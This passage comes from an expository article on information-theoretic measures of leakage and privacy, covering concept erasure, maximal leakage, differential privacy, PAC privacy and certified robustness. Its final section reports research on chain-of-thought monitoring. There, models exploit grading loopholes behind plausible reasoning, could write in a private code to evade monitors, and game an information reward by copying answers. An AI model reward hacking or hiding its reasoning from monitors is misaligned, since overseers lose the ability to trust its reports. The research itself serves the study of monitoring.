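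He and colleagues found this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the linear detector's score from 0.907 to 0.731 and made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker still identified the tube with a score of 0.771. A variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis brought the linear detector back up to 0.865 with about the same leakage (0.767). This variant would be the wrong choice for a bank that wants equal approval rates, because it deliberately keeps the part of S that the outcome reveals.

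Later layers of a network can also rebuild what an eraser removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how extended a celestial object appears. After the next attention sub-layer, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without erasure. The eraser had equalised only the average over all positions in the input, so the individual positions could still carry the information.

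Belrose and colleagues had anticipated that later layers would need treatment and proposed "concept scrubbing", which fits LEACE at each layer in turn, using activations already changed by earlier erasures. When they scrubbed parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied heavily on linear information about grammar. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

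They also conjecture that no tractable edit can stop nonlinear readers in general without destroying useful content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. One attempt to stop them maps Z into a much larger space of nonlinear features and erases linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against linear readers of those features. It would give independence if the features were close to Gaussian, as in the earlier Gaussian exception. Their method trains encoders step by step to reduce a nonlinear version of HSIC that is zero only under independence.

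Such methods work better than the conjecture might suggest. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports near-random probe accuracy when its eraser keeps few dimensions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced gender accuracy on the BERT biographies to about 56%, roughly chance, while keeping profession accuracy at 74%. At the same level of erasure, the two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at 56% and 61%.

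Simai and colleagues also prove that if Z is independent of S, and a decoder can reconstruct the original perfectly from Z and S, then no other independent encoding keeps more information. Training on a finite sample does not establish either premise, so the evidence that gender is gone comes from statistical tests and from classifiers that failed to find it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) rightly describes its own probes after erasure as "restricted attacks, not information-theoretic certificates".

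### Maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation can be repaired by letting the adversary's search into the definition. The maximal correlation of S and Z is the largest correlation that any function of one can have with any function of the other:

ρₘ(S,Z) = max corr(g(S), f(Z))

The maximum (strictly, a supremum) is over all functions with finite, non-zero variance. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces the idea to Hirschfeld in 1935, with later work by Gebelein and Rényi. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains that maximal correlation is zero if and only if the variables are independent, whereas ordinary correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. For the encoder that outputs +1, −1 or 0, maximal correlation equals 1 because Z² correlates perfectly with S. Like mutual information, maximal correlation with S can't increase at a later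 stage, because any function of Ŷ is a function of Z and perhaps some independent randomness.

The link to behaviour takes three lines. Let f(Z) be any score between 0 and 1, such as a probability of approval, let the groups be equally large, and let Δ be the gap between their average scores. Then

cov(S, f(Z)) = ¼ · Δ

|cov(S, f(Z))| ≤ ρₘ · sd(S) · sd(f(Z)) ≤ ρₘ · ½ · ½

Δ ≤ ρₘ

The middle line uses the definition of ρₘ and the fact that no variable between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation above ½. So a maximal correlation of 0.1 limits every later model, linear or not, to a gap of 10 points. For unequal groups, the limit is ρₘ / (2√(π(1 − π))), which is 17 points if one group makes up 10% of applicants.

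When the two groups are the same size, some scoring rule produces a gap of at least ρₘ², so the worst gap lies between ρₘ² and ρₘ. The noisy encoder has a maximal correlation of 0.5, and its worst gap is at the upper limit of 50 points. The encoder that reveals the applicant's sex in one file out of ten has a maximal correlation of 0.32 and a worst gap of 10 points, which is the lower limit. A bank that knew only that encoder's maximal correlation would have to allow for a gap of 32 points, slightly below the 37-point bound from its mutual information of 0.1 bits.

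## Rare severe failures and the measures that bound them

An approval gap is an average over applicants, so an average such as mutual information is a reasonable way to control it. Other failures do all their damage in a single run. Suppose a server holds a 128-bit encryption key K, with all values equally likely, and a faulty stage writes a log entry Y on every run. In one run out of 1,000, at random, the entry contains the whole key. Otherwise it is blank. Then

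I(K;Y) = 0.001 · 128 + 0.999 · 0 = 0.128 bits

This stage would pass an audit that allows one bit per run, and its maximal correlation is also small, about 0.03. But someone who reads the log for 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of obtaining the key.

A stage that instead published the first bit of the key, flipped about 29% of the time, would also leak 0.128 bits. It would make a single guess at the whole key only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, while the faulty log makes it about 3 · 10³⁵ times as likely. Mutual information is the same for both because it weights what each output reveals by how often that output occurs.

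### Similar leaks, different risks

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows that the problem does not depend on rare faults. His pair of programs, described earlier for 32-bit secrets, works for secrets of any length 8k bits. One program publishes the last k + 1 bits, and the other publishes the whole secret only if it is divisible by eight. Both are deterministic, so each leaks the entropy of its output. For the program that tests divisibility, this is

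H(Y) = ⅞ · log(8/7) + ⅛ · 8k ≈ k + 0.17 bits

The program that tests divisibility is always slightly safer, by mutual information, than the one that publishes the last k + 1 bits of the key. With a 128-bit key, the first program leaks 16.17 bits and the second leaks 17. But an attacker who sees the output guesses the key correctly one time in eight with the first program, and one time in 2¹¹¹ with the second.

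Fano's inequality doesn't distinguish the two programs. For a 32-bit secret whose last five bits are public, it guarantees only that the attacker fails at least 81% of the time, while the true failure rate is above 99.99999%. For the program that tests divisibility, the bound approaches the true failure rate, 7/8, as the secret gets longer. Smith concludes that nobody can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it must hold for the worst system that leaks a given number of bits.

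Averages of other quantities can mislead in the same way. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses a scheme that publishes a string of secret bits either unchanged or with every bit flipped, depending on a coin toss. The attacker's best reconstruction gets half the bits wrong on average, the worst possible score, but the attacker can always recover the whole string within two guesses.

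### Min-entropy leakage

Smith proposes to measure the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before seeing any output, the attacker does best to name the most probable value, which is right with probability V(X). After seeing y, the attacker names the value that is most probable given y, and is right with probability V(X|Y) on average:

V(X) = maxₓ P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ P(x) · P(y|x)

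Min-entropy leakage = log(V(X|Y)/V(X))

The name comes from log(1/V(X)), the min-entropy of X. If X has N equally likely values and the program is deterministic, each possible output adds 1/N to the sum, so the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Publishing five bits allows 32 outputs and leaks 5 bits, as before. The 32-bit program that tests divisibility has 2²⁹ + 1 outputs, so its leakage rises from 4.2 bits to 29. For the faulty log, V rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 1/1,000, so the leakage is 118 bits.

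This number still can't describe every threat. Smith considers a program that publishes all but the last three bits of any 32-bit secret. It also leaks 29 bits. This program is worse than the one that tests divisibility if the attacker can guess several times, because eight guesses are always enough to find the secret. But the divisibility program may be worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because its output shows the attacker when a guess is certain to be right.

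A cap on how much each test leaks also fails to separate tests that leak very different amounts when repeated. Testing whether a secret number equals a given guess has two possible outputs, and so does testing whether the number is larger. Each test leaks 1 bit. But 20 equality tests can distinguish at most 21 cases, or 4.4 bits, while 20 well-chosen comparisons can distinguish about a million, or 20 bits.

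Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when the output reveals a good deal. The noisy encoder's output Z agrees with the applicant's sex S three times in four. If the group S = 1 makes up 10% of applicants, only a quarter of applicants with Z = 1 belong to it, so the best guess is S = 0 whatever Z is. That guess is right 90% of the time with or without Z, so the leakage is zero. A scoring model that copies Z still produces an approval gap of 50 points. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over the relative merits of Shannon's measure and min-entropy.

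### Maximal leakage

A designer rarely knows what an attacker wants, so Issa and colleagues define maximal leakage over all possible discrete targets. The target might be the whole file X, one field in it, or some property calculated from several fields. Let U be any such target, which may be a randomized function of X. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over all choices of U, by which seeing Y raises the chance of guessing U correctly. A leak of ℓ bits therefore makes a correct guess at most 2^ℓ times as likely. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password, 3 bits of maximal leakage would raise that chance to at most eight in a million.

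The search over all targets has a simple solution:

L(X→Y) = log Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x)

Issa and colleagues prove that the value stays the same if the attacker has several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or chooses the target after seeing Y. Later stages cannot increase it, and it is never lower than the mutual information.

The formula doesn't contain the probabilities of the values of X, only the list of values that can occur. For two groups, the sum equals 1 + TV(P₁,P₀), so maximal leakage fixes the largest approval gap exactly:

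Δ ≤ 2^L − 1

The noisy encoder has a maximal leakage of 0.58 bits, and therefore a worst gap of 50 points, whether the group S = 1 makes up half of the applicants or a tenth. To limit the gap to 10 points, the bank must cap maximal leakage at 0.14 bits. The cap on mutual information had to be 0.0072 bits for equal groups, and it excluded many encoders with gaps well below 10 points.

This link applies to leakage about S. Limiting leakage about the whole file X is much stricter, since an encoder that passes on each applicant's income leaks many bits about X even if income is unrelated to sex. In *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024) define a version of maximal leakage for one known secret that allows for every possible distribution of the underlying data. They show that computing it is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in all cases, but takes only polynomial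 time for deterministic releases.

Issa and colleagues deliberately tolerate a revealing output if it is rare enough. If the faulty log contained the key with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, its maximal leakage would be only 1 bit, because an attacker who guesses blindly has the same chance. At a probability of one in a billion, it would be 98 bits. The measure is therefore very strict about rare events when the key is long, but much less so when the secret has few possible values.

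### Leakage of a single output

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, compare two stages that receive a secret with three equally likely values. One stage outputs the true value two thirds of the time and each wrong value one sixth of the time. The other works as follows:

| Secret | Output a | Output b | Output c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
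| 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Both stages have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. But output c, which occurs in one run out of six, proves that the secret is 3, while no output of the symmetrical stage proves anything. Pointwise maximal leakage gives each output its own number:

ℓ(X→y) = log maxₓ P(x|y)/P(x)

The quantity ℓ is 1 bit for output a, 0.58 bits for b and 1.58 bits for c. For the symmetrical stage, it is 1 bit for every output. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of 2^ℓ over the outputs.

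A designer can require that ℓ stay below a limit for every output, or for all outputs except a share δ. A limit on every output still holds after later processing, but Saeidian and colleagues point out that a limit with exceptions isn't guaranteed to. Suppose the two sexes are equally common and no output should make either sex more than 75% likely. The encoder outputs A for 40% of applicants, of whom exactly 75% are women. It outputs B for 1%, all of them women, and C for everyone else. Only B breaks the limit, so δ is 1%. If a later stage merges A and B, 75.6% of the applicants with the merged output are women. That is only slightly over the limit, but it affects 41% of applicants instead of the permitted 1%. Saeidian and colleagues therefore define a stricter version that counts every event a later stage could construct from the outputs.

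### Differential privacy

Pointwise leakage still requires a distribution for the secret. Differential privacy needs none. In the definition restated by Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, a program M is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record and any set W of outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ W) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no person's record can make any result more than about 10.5% more likely. This holds for every record in every database, including the records of people with very unusual data.

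In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before sending it, and the condition compares any two values of that record. Issa and colleagues show that this condition also limits the factor by which a guess can improve, but the limit holds for every output and every distribution of the secret. The noisy encoder satisfies the condition for S with e^ε = 3, since each output is at most three times as likely in one group as in the other. The approval gap is then at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is again 50 points.

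The term δ can allow the failure that the definition was meant to exclude. If we treat any two keys as neighbours, the faulty log satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. A program that published an entire medical database in one run out of 1,000 would also satisfy it with the same values. A designer who wants protection from rare disasters has to make δ smaller than the largest acceptable probability of a disaster.

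For the examples so far, with δ = 0 and everything in bits, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Faulty log, 128-bit key | 32-bit secret if divisible by eight | Last five of 32 bits | Noisy encoder, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.128 | 4.17 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 118 | 29 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Maximal leakage | 118 | 29 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Pointwise leakage of the worst output | 128 | 32 | 5 | 0.58 |
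| Local differential privacy, ε | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.58 |

The bottom row is infinite for any deterministic stage that has more than one output, even the one that publishes only five bits. Meeting the definition requires enough random noise to cover the largest change that one record could cause. Xiao and Devadas (2022) point out in *PAC Privacy* that calculating this largest change is NP-hard in general. The usual way to train a network with differential privacy avoids the calculation by clipping each example's contribution and adding noise at every training step, but this can badly reduce the model's usefulness.

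In practice, designers sometimes choose a large ε. Saeidian and colleagues cite an analysis of Apple's deployment, which found that one user's total ε could reach 16 per day. This gives a factor of e¹⁶, or almost nine million.

A small ε doesn't protect facts about the whole population either. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding zero-mean noise to every record. The noise can hide each individual, but it averages out over a large dataset, so anyone can estimate the true mean. This kind of differential privacy therefore doesn't hide a lender's overall default rate, for example.

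### What a cap in bits still guarantees

Xiao and Devadas defend mutual information, on the condition that the distribution of the data is known. They call a release PAC private ("probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) if no attacker can meet a chosen criterion with more than a stated probability. The criterion might be to name one record exactly or to reconstruct an image within some error. Let p be the best chance of success without the output Y, and s the chance with it. Then

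s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof compares the real situation with one in which Y has the same distribution but is independent of X. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions is I(X;Y). Whether the attacker succeeds depends only on X, Y and the attacker's own randomness, so the KL divergence between the two success rates is at most I(X;Y), by the data-processing inequality for KL divergence. In the independent case, the attacker succeeds with probability at most p.

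For example, Xiao and Devadas consider a record with 100 equally likely values, so that p is 1%, and a cap of 1 nat. The attacker's chance is then at most 36%. If the database consists of n such records, drawn independently, and the program treats them all alike, the same cap on the whole database limits the attacker's chance for each record to at most 17% for n = 10 and 6% for n = 50.

Applied to the faulty log, the inequality limits the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one run to 0.11%, barely above the true 0.1%. So the cap of 0.128 bits did bound the disaster. The auditor's mistake was to treat 0.128 bits as a small leak. To keep the chance of losing a 128-bit key below one in a billion, the cap has to be about a ten-millionth of a bit. (The same conversion applies to a KL limit on how far training may move a model, where a small budget can still leave room for rare, very bad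 outputs.)

The practical attraction of PAC privacy is that a designer can enforce the cap without analysing the program. The designer runs the program on many simulated datasets, measures how much the outputs vary, and adds Gaussian noise to match. For an output that is a single number with variance v, and noise with variance σ²,

I(X; Y + noise) ≤ ½ · ln(1 + v/σ²) nats

When the noise has the same variance as the output, the cap is 0.35 nats. For outputs with many components, the amount of noise needed depends on how many directions the output actually varies in, whereas differential privacy generally needs noise that grows with the number of components. Because the designer estimates the output's variance from simulations, the cap holds with high probability rather than certainty.

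The variance is an average, though. Suppose a hospital's published total is 1,000 units higher if a particular patient with a rare illness is in the data, which happens with probability 1/1,000, and nothing else varies. The variance is about 1,000, so noise with a standard deviation of 32 is enough to meet the cap of 0.35 nats. But if the patient is in the data, the total rises by more than 30 standard deviations of the noise, so anyone who sees the total can tell the patient is there. The guarantee still holds, because an attacker who always guesses "absent" is already right 99.9% of the time. Differential privacy would require the hospital to scale the noise to the full 1,000 units.

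Zhang and Vorobeychik object to PAC privacy for the opposite reason, that it adds more noise than the cap requires. They prove that the Gaussian formula is exact only if the noisy output is Gaussian, and that otherwise it overstates the leak by the KL divergence between the output's true distribution and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Their alternative, Residual-PAC privacy, chooses the noise by solving a game against an attacker, and they report a consistently better trade-off between privacy and usefulness in their experiments. More accurate accounting lets a designer meet an average guarantee with less noise, but it doesn't protect against the rare severe leak. In the hospital example, the true leak cannot exceed 0.008 nats even without noise, so a designer who used the full cap of 0.35 nats would add no noise, and the patient would be even easier to spot.

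The other weakness is the assumption about what the attacker knows. Xiao and Devadas allow for extra knowledge by replacing I(X;Y) with the mutual information given that knowledge, which can be much larger. For the birthday encoder, it rose from 0 bits to 1 once the attacker knew the date of birth.

### From a divergence to a guarantee for one input

Differential privacy covers every record because it compares the output distributions of two particular inputs. The same comparison can show that a small change to an input will not alter a prediction. Image classifiers need this guarantee because an attacker can often make them name the wrong object by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice.

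*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, the method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of x, then runs f on each copy. The class that f is most likely to return is g's prediction. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a guarantee for this construction directly from differential privacy inequalities.

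Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class A on a noisy copy of x. Now an attacker adds a change δ to the image, with length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and the probability of A becomes q. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different centres. The KL divergence between them is ‖δ‖²/2σ² nats. Everything f does is later processing, so

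q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ‖δ‖²/2σ²

As long as q stays above ½, A still wins the vote. Setting q = ½ and solving for the length gives a certified radius, within which no change can alter g's prediction:

‖δ‖ < σ · √(−ln(4p(1 − p)))

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.90. The calculation doesn't use the distribution of images or assume anything about f. It works because the designer adds the noise and therefore knows the divergence for every possible change.

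Cohen and colleagues obtain a larger radius by asking which classifier would do worst. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p near x, the one that loses most when the image moves by δ divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier,

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Since q exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the radius is 0.5 · 2.33 = 1.16. It cannot be any larger if p is all we know about f, because the flat classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

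The KL calculation falls short because it reduces the difference between the two Gaussians to one number. Other choices of divergence do worse here:

| Basis of the certificate | Radius for σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Worst possible classifier | 1.16 |
| KL divergence, changed image relative to original | 0.90 |
| Total variation | 0.66 |
| KL divergence, original relative to changed image | 0.56 |

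The order matters because the divergence between the success rates p and q depends on it, even though the divergence between the two Gaussians is the same either way. The weaker calculations remain useful for other kinds of noise, where the worst classifier may be harder to find. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) extends the method to arbitrary noise distributions, using a family of divergences that includes KL divergence and total variation. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, studies how the choice of divergence changes the guarantee.

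### Certificates in practice

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the likely most common class and another 100,000 to set a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. They certify the input if that limit is above ½ and abstain otherwise. For any given input, the chance of issuing an invalid certificate is at most 0.1%, so someone who runs the procedure on 10,000 images should expect up to ten invalid certificates. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 agree.

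They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a change of radius 1 can alter one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
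| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image from f. Cohen and colleagues also had to train f on noisy images, because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. These figures date from 2019 and are weak evidence of what current networks could achieve. The method was still in use in 2024, when *Certified PEFTSmoothing* called it the state of the art for certifying images against changes of limited length. That paper also describes a variant called denoised smoothing, which avoids training f from scratch.

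A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. The certificate also applies only to g, so a company that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee.

The length of the change is a poor measure of how different two images look. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels, so the rotated version can easily lie outside the certified radius even though a person would barely notice the difference. Each certificate is also specific to one image. The 49% in the table is an average over test images, and a new photograph needs its own noisy copies and certificate. Formal verification aims to prove properties of a whole set of inputs without adding noise.

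An attacker can also exploit the abstentions. A perturbation within the certified radius can push the probability of the winning class down to just above ½, where a vote over a limited number of noisy copies rarely produces a clear winner. The system then abstains, which the certificate permits. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, g abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000. The rate could be far higher under attack. In a self-driving car, a classifier that abstains on a stop sign may be as dangerous as one that misidentifies it.

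## Why information that is present may not be used

An upper bound on the information at one stage also applies to every later stage, but a lower bound does not, because a later stage may leave the information unused or be unable to decode it.

A lower bound on the information at the output also applies to every earlier stage that the information must pass through. Since I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z), an auditor who finds 0.1 bits about sex in the decisions knows that Z carries at least 0.1 bits too, provided no information about sex reaches the decisions by bypassing Z. Finding a useful signal at an early stage, however, does not show that any of it reaches the output.

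### Information that nobody can find

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random and is impractical to reverse. Suppose someone computes 256-bit hashes of a random 128-bit number X and of X + 1, then deletes X. The two hashes share 128 bits of mutual information, because two inputs almost never have the same hash, so the first hash determines X and X determines the second hash. But if the function is as strong as cryptographers intend, the only way to find the connection is to try values of X until one fits. At a billion billion tries per second, that would take about five trillion years on average.

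Wentworth objected that correlation can be zero even when two variables are related. Mutual information, by contrast, can be large even when nobody could ever detect the relationship. At worst, this means a cap on mutual information rejects some encoders that are safe in practice, such as one that includes the applicant's sex in encrypted form when no vendor has the private key. It undermines a floor, though, because even 128 bits of mutual information may be of no use to any later stage.

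### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace Shannon's unlimited reader with a chosen family V of predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor f gives a probability for every value of S, and its loss is the average of log(1/probability) for the true value. Usable information is the amount by which seeing Z reduces the lowest loss in the family:

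H_V(S|Z) = min over f in V of E[log(1/f(S|Z))]

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

H_V(S) is the lowest loss without Z. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum.) V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Take the earlier encoder that outputs +1 or −1 at random for one group and 0 for the other, and let V be logistic regression. No predictor in V beats a constant guess until Z is squared:

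I_V(Z→S) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I_V(Z²→S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point, that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of total information but little that a restricted decoder can use.

Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage. Decrypting a message does not increase its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it makes the plans much easier to predict. Usable information also depends on direction, since multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard.

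In one of their experiments, digits move across 20 video frames by a deterministic rule, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information. With an image-prediction network as the family V, usable information still reflected the distance between frames well enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine apart.

Because of this violation, a cap on the usable information in Z covers a later stage t only if applying t and then any predictor in V gives another predictor in V. In that case, the cap already applies to every predictor in V that takes t(Z) as input. Linear stages meet this condition when V is the class of linear predictors, but squaring does not. Xu and colleagues found on three fairness datasets, including Adult and Heritage Health, that encoders trained to hide a protected attribute from one class of neural network worked well against that class but leaked the attribute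 to other classes.

A lower bound on usable information is more useful than one on mutual information, because it shows that some predictor in V does well on average. If the bank can find and deploy that predictor, the bound guarantees how well its output does on average. The guarantee does not cover a vendor who uses a different model.

### Epiplexity

Usable information requires a target, such as sex or repayment. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure without one, which asks how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. Let X now be the whole dataset. Among all programs that assign probabilities to X within a time limit T, choose the program P* that minimises

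|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Shannon's entropy has no time limit and doesn't count the length of the program.

A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches k random bits into a much longer string of n bits that no fast program can tell from true randomness. The string's Shannon entropy is at most k, because the original bits determine the whole string. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for a fast observer, the time-bounded entropy is nearly n and the epiplexity stays close to a constant, which means the string is almost all noise to that observer, with almost nothing to learn.

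They also trained language models to predict the final state of a row of 64 binary cells from its starting state. A fixed rule updates the row 48 times, setting each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under any such rule, the starting row determines the final row, so no uncertainty remains by Shannon's measure. But the models mastered rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving as training continued on rule 54, the only one of the three with high epiplexity.

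The order of the data also affects what a model learns from it. A chess record contains the same total Shannon information whether it gives the moves before or after the final position. Putting the position first made the records harder for a model to predict, but the model extracted more structure from them.

Epiplexity measures the structure a model learns from data, and a rough estimate of it is the area between the model's training loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous method usually gives a value several times smaller, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because the learned structure may be irrelevant to it. The measure may help in choosing training data, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum quality of output.

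### Equal information, unequal representations

For some years, a popular way to train encoders without labels was to maximise an estimate of mutual information. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested whether mutual information explained why these methods worked. The researchers cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and encoded each half with a network that is invertible by design. Because an invertible encoder loses no information, the true mutual information between the two encodings was the same whatever the weights were.

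A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half of the image identifies the digit about 85% of the time. Training the encoders to maximise the estimate of mutual information raised accuracy above this baseline, even though the true mutual information could not change. When Tschannen and colleagues trained the same architecture to make a linear classifier fail, accuracy dropped below the baseline, again with no loss of information. The improvement came from the estimate's bias towards encodings that a simple classifier can use.

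In another test, the encoders could discard information. The estimate relied on a second function, called a critic, that scores whether two halves belong together. Flexible critics gave tighter lower bounds on mutual information, but simple critics led to better digit classification. These experiments were small and used an easy dataset, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in large systems. Still, the results with invertible encoders are enough to refute the idea that a representation with as much information as possible must be good.

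### Features that a probe finds and the model ignores

Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict an attribute from a network's internal representation. A successful probe gives a lower bound on how much usable information the representation contains about the attribute, but it does not show that the network uses that information.

Suppose Z consists of an income score and a bit for sex, and that income is independent of sex. The scoring model uses only income. A probe predicts sex from Z with perfect accuracy, yet I(S;Ŷ) is zero. To find out that the model ignores sex, the auditor has to change the bit for sex and check whether any decision changes.

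Belrose and colleagues ran a test of this kind, called concept scrubbing. It made the language model's predictions worse, which is much better evidence that the model used the scrubbed information than a probe's accuracy would have been.

If erasing an attribute changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still use the attribute. Suppose Z holds two copies of the bit for sex, and the model approves whenever either copy is 1. Setting one copy to zero changes no decision, although every decision depends on sex. Later layers can also rebuild an attribute from information that the eraser missed, as in the astronomy model described earlier.

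### Reading a model's written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model, the monitor, can read this text for signs that the first model will cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how much this monitoring can help.

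Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the answer, and Y a property of the answer, such as whether it cheats. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best one that sees only X. With information in nats,

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

Reading Z can improve a guess about Y only as far as it changes the probabilities of Y. The average change, measured by total variation, is at most √(I(Y;Z|X)/2) by Pinsker's inequality. This limit is half the published one. If the reasoning contains 0.02 nats of information about cheating, the published bound allows an uplift of 20 percentage points and the tighter bound allows 10.

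Zero information therefore means zero uplift, but positive information doesn't guarantee any. Suppose that a model cheats on 10% of its answers to some prompt, and that a mention of the test cases in its reasoning raises the chance to 40%. The best single guess is still "not cheating" in every case, so accuracy stays at 90%. (The monitor could still use the mention to choose which answers a person should check.)

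The reasoning may also be informative about the wrong thing. Anwar and colleagues split its information about the answer into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

A reader can learn a good deal about a program's code from reasoning that determines its variable names, but perhaps nothing about whether the code cheats. If so, all of the reasoning's information about the code is in the last term.

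A real monitor does worse than the best possible one. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two errors, each an average KL divergence:

- The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the answer from the prompt and the reasoning. It can be large if the model writes in a private code.
- The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it saw the answer.

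A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, because it can use its own probabilities to predict its answers. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.

Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on coding, mathematics and the translation of theorems into formal language. Each task had a loophole that earned full reward. In mathematics, for example, the checker accepted any negative number. On the mathematics and translation tasks, the written reasoning became misleading even when training did not reward the model for fooling a monitor. The model wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Z contained useful information that the model did not use in its answer. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor's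 check made the problem worse.

On the coding and mathematics tasks, adding a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the answer kept monitoring accurate and largely prevented cheating. On the translation task, the reward reduced but did not eliminate cheating, and monitoring accuracy was only weakly related to the information estimate. The reward raises I(O;Z|X), which is only an upper limit on the information about cheating, so the theorem does not guarantee the improvement seen in these experiments.

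A model might also earn this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. However, a judge model classified only about 1% of cases as deliberate gaming.

### Whether more reasoning can help without new evidence

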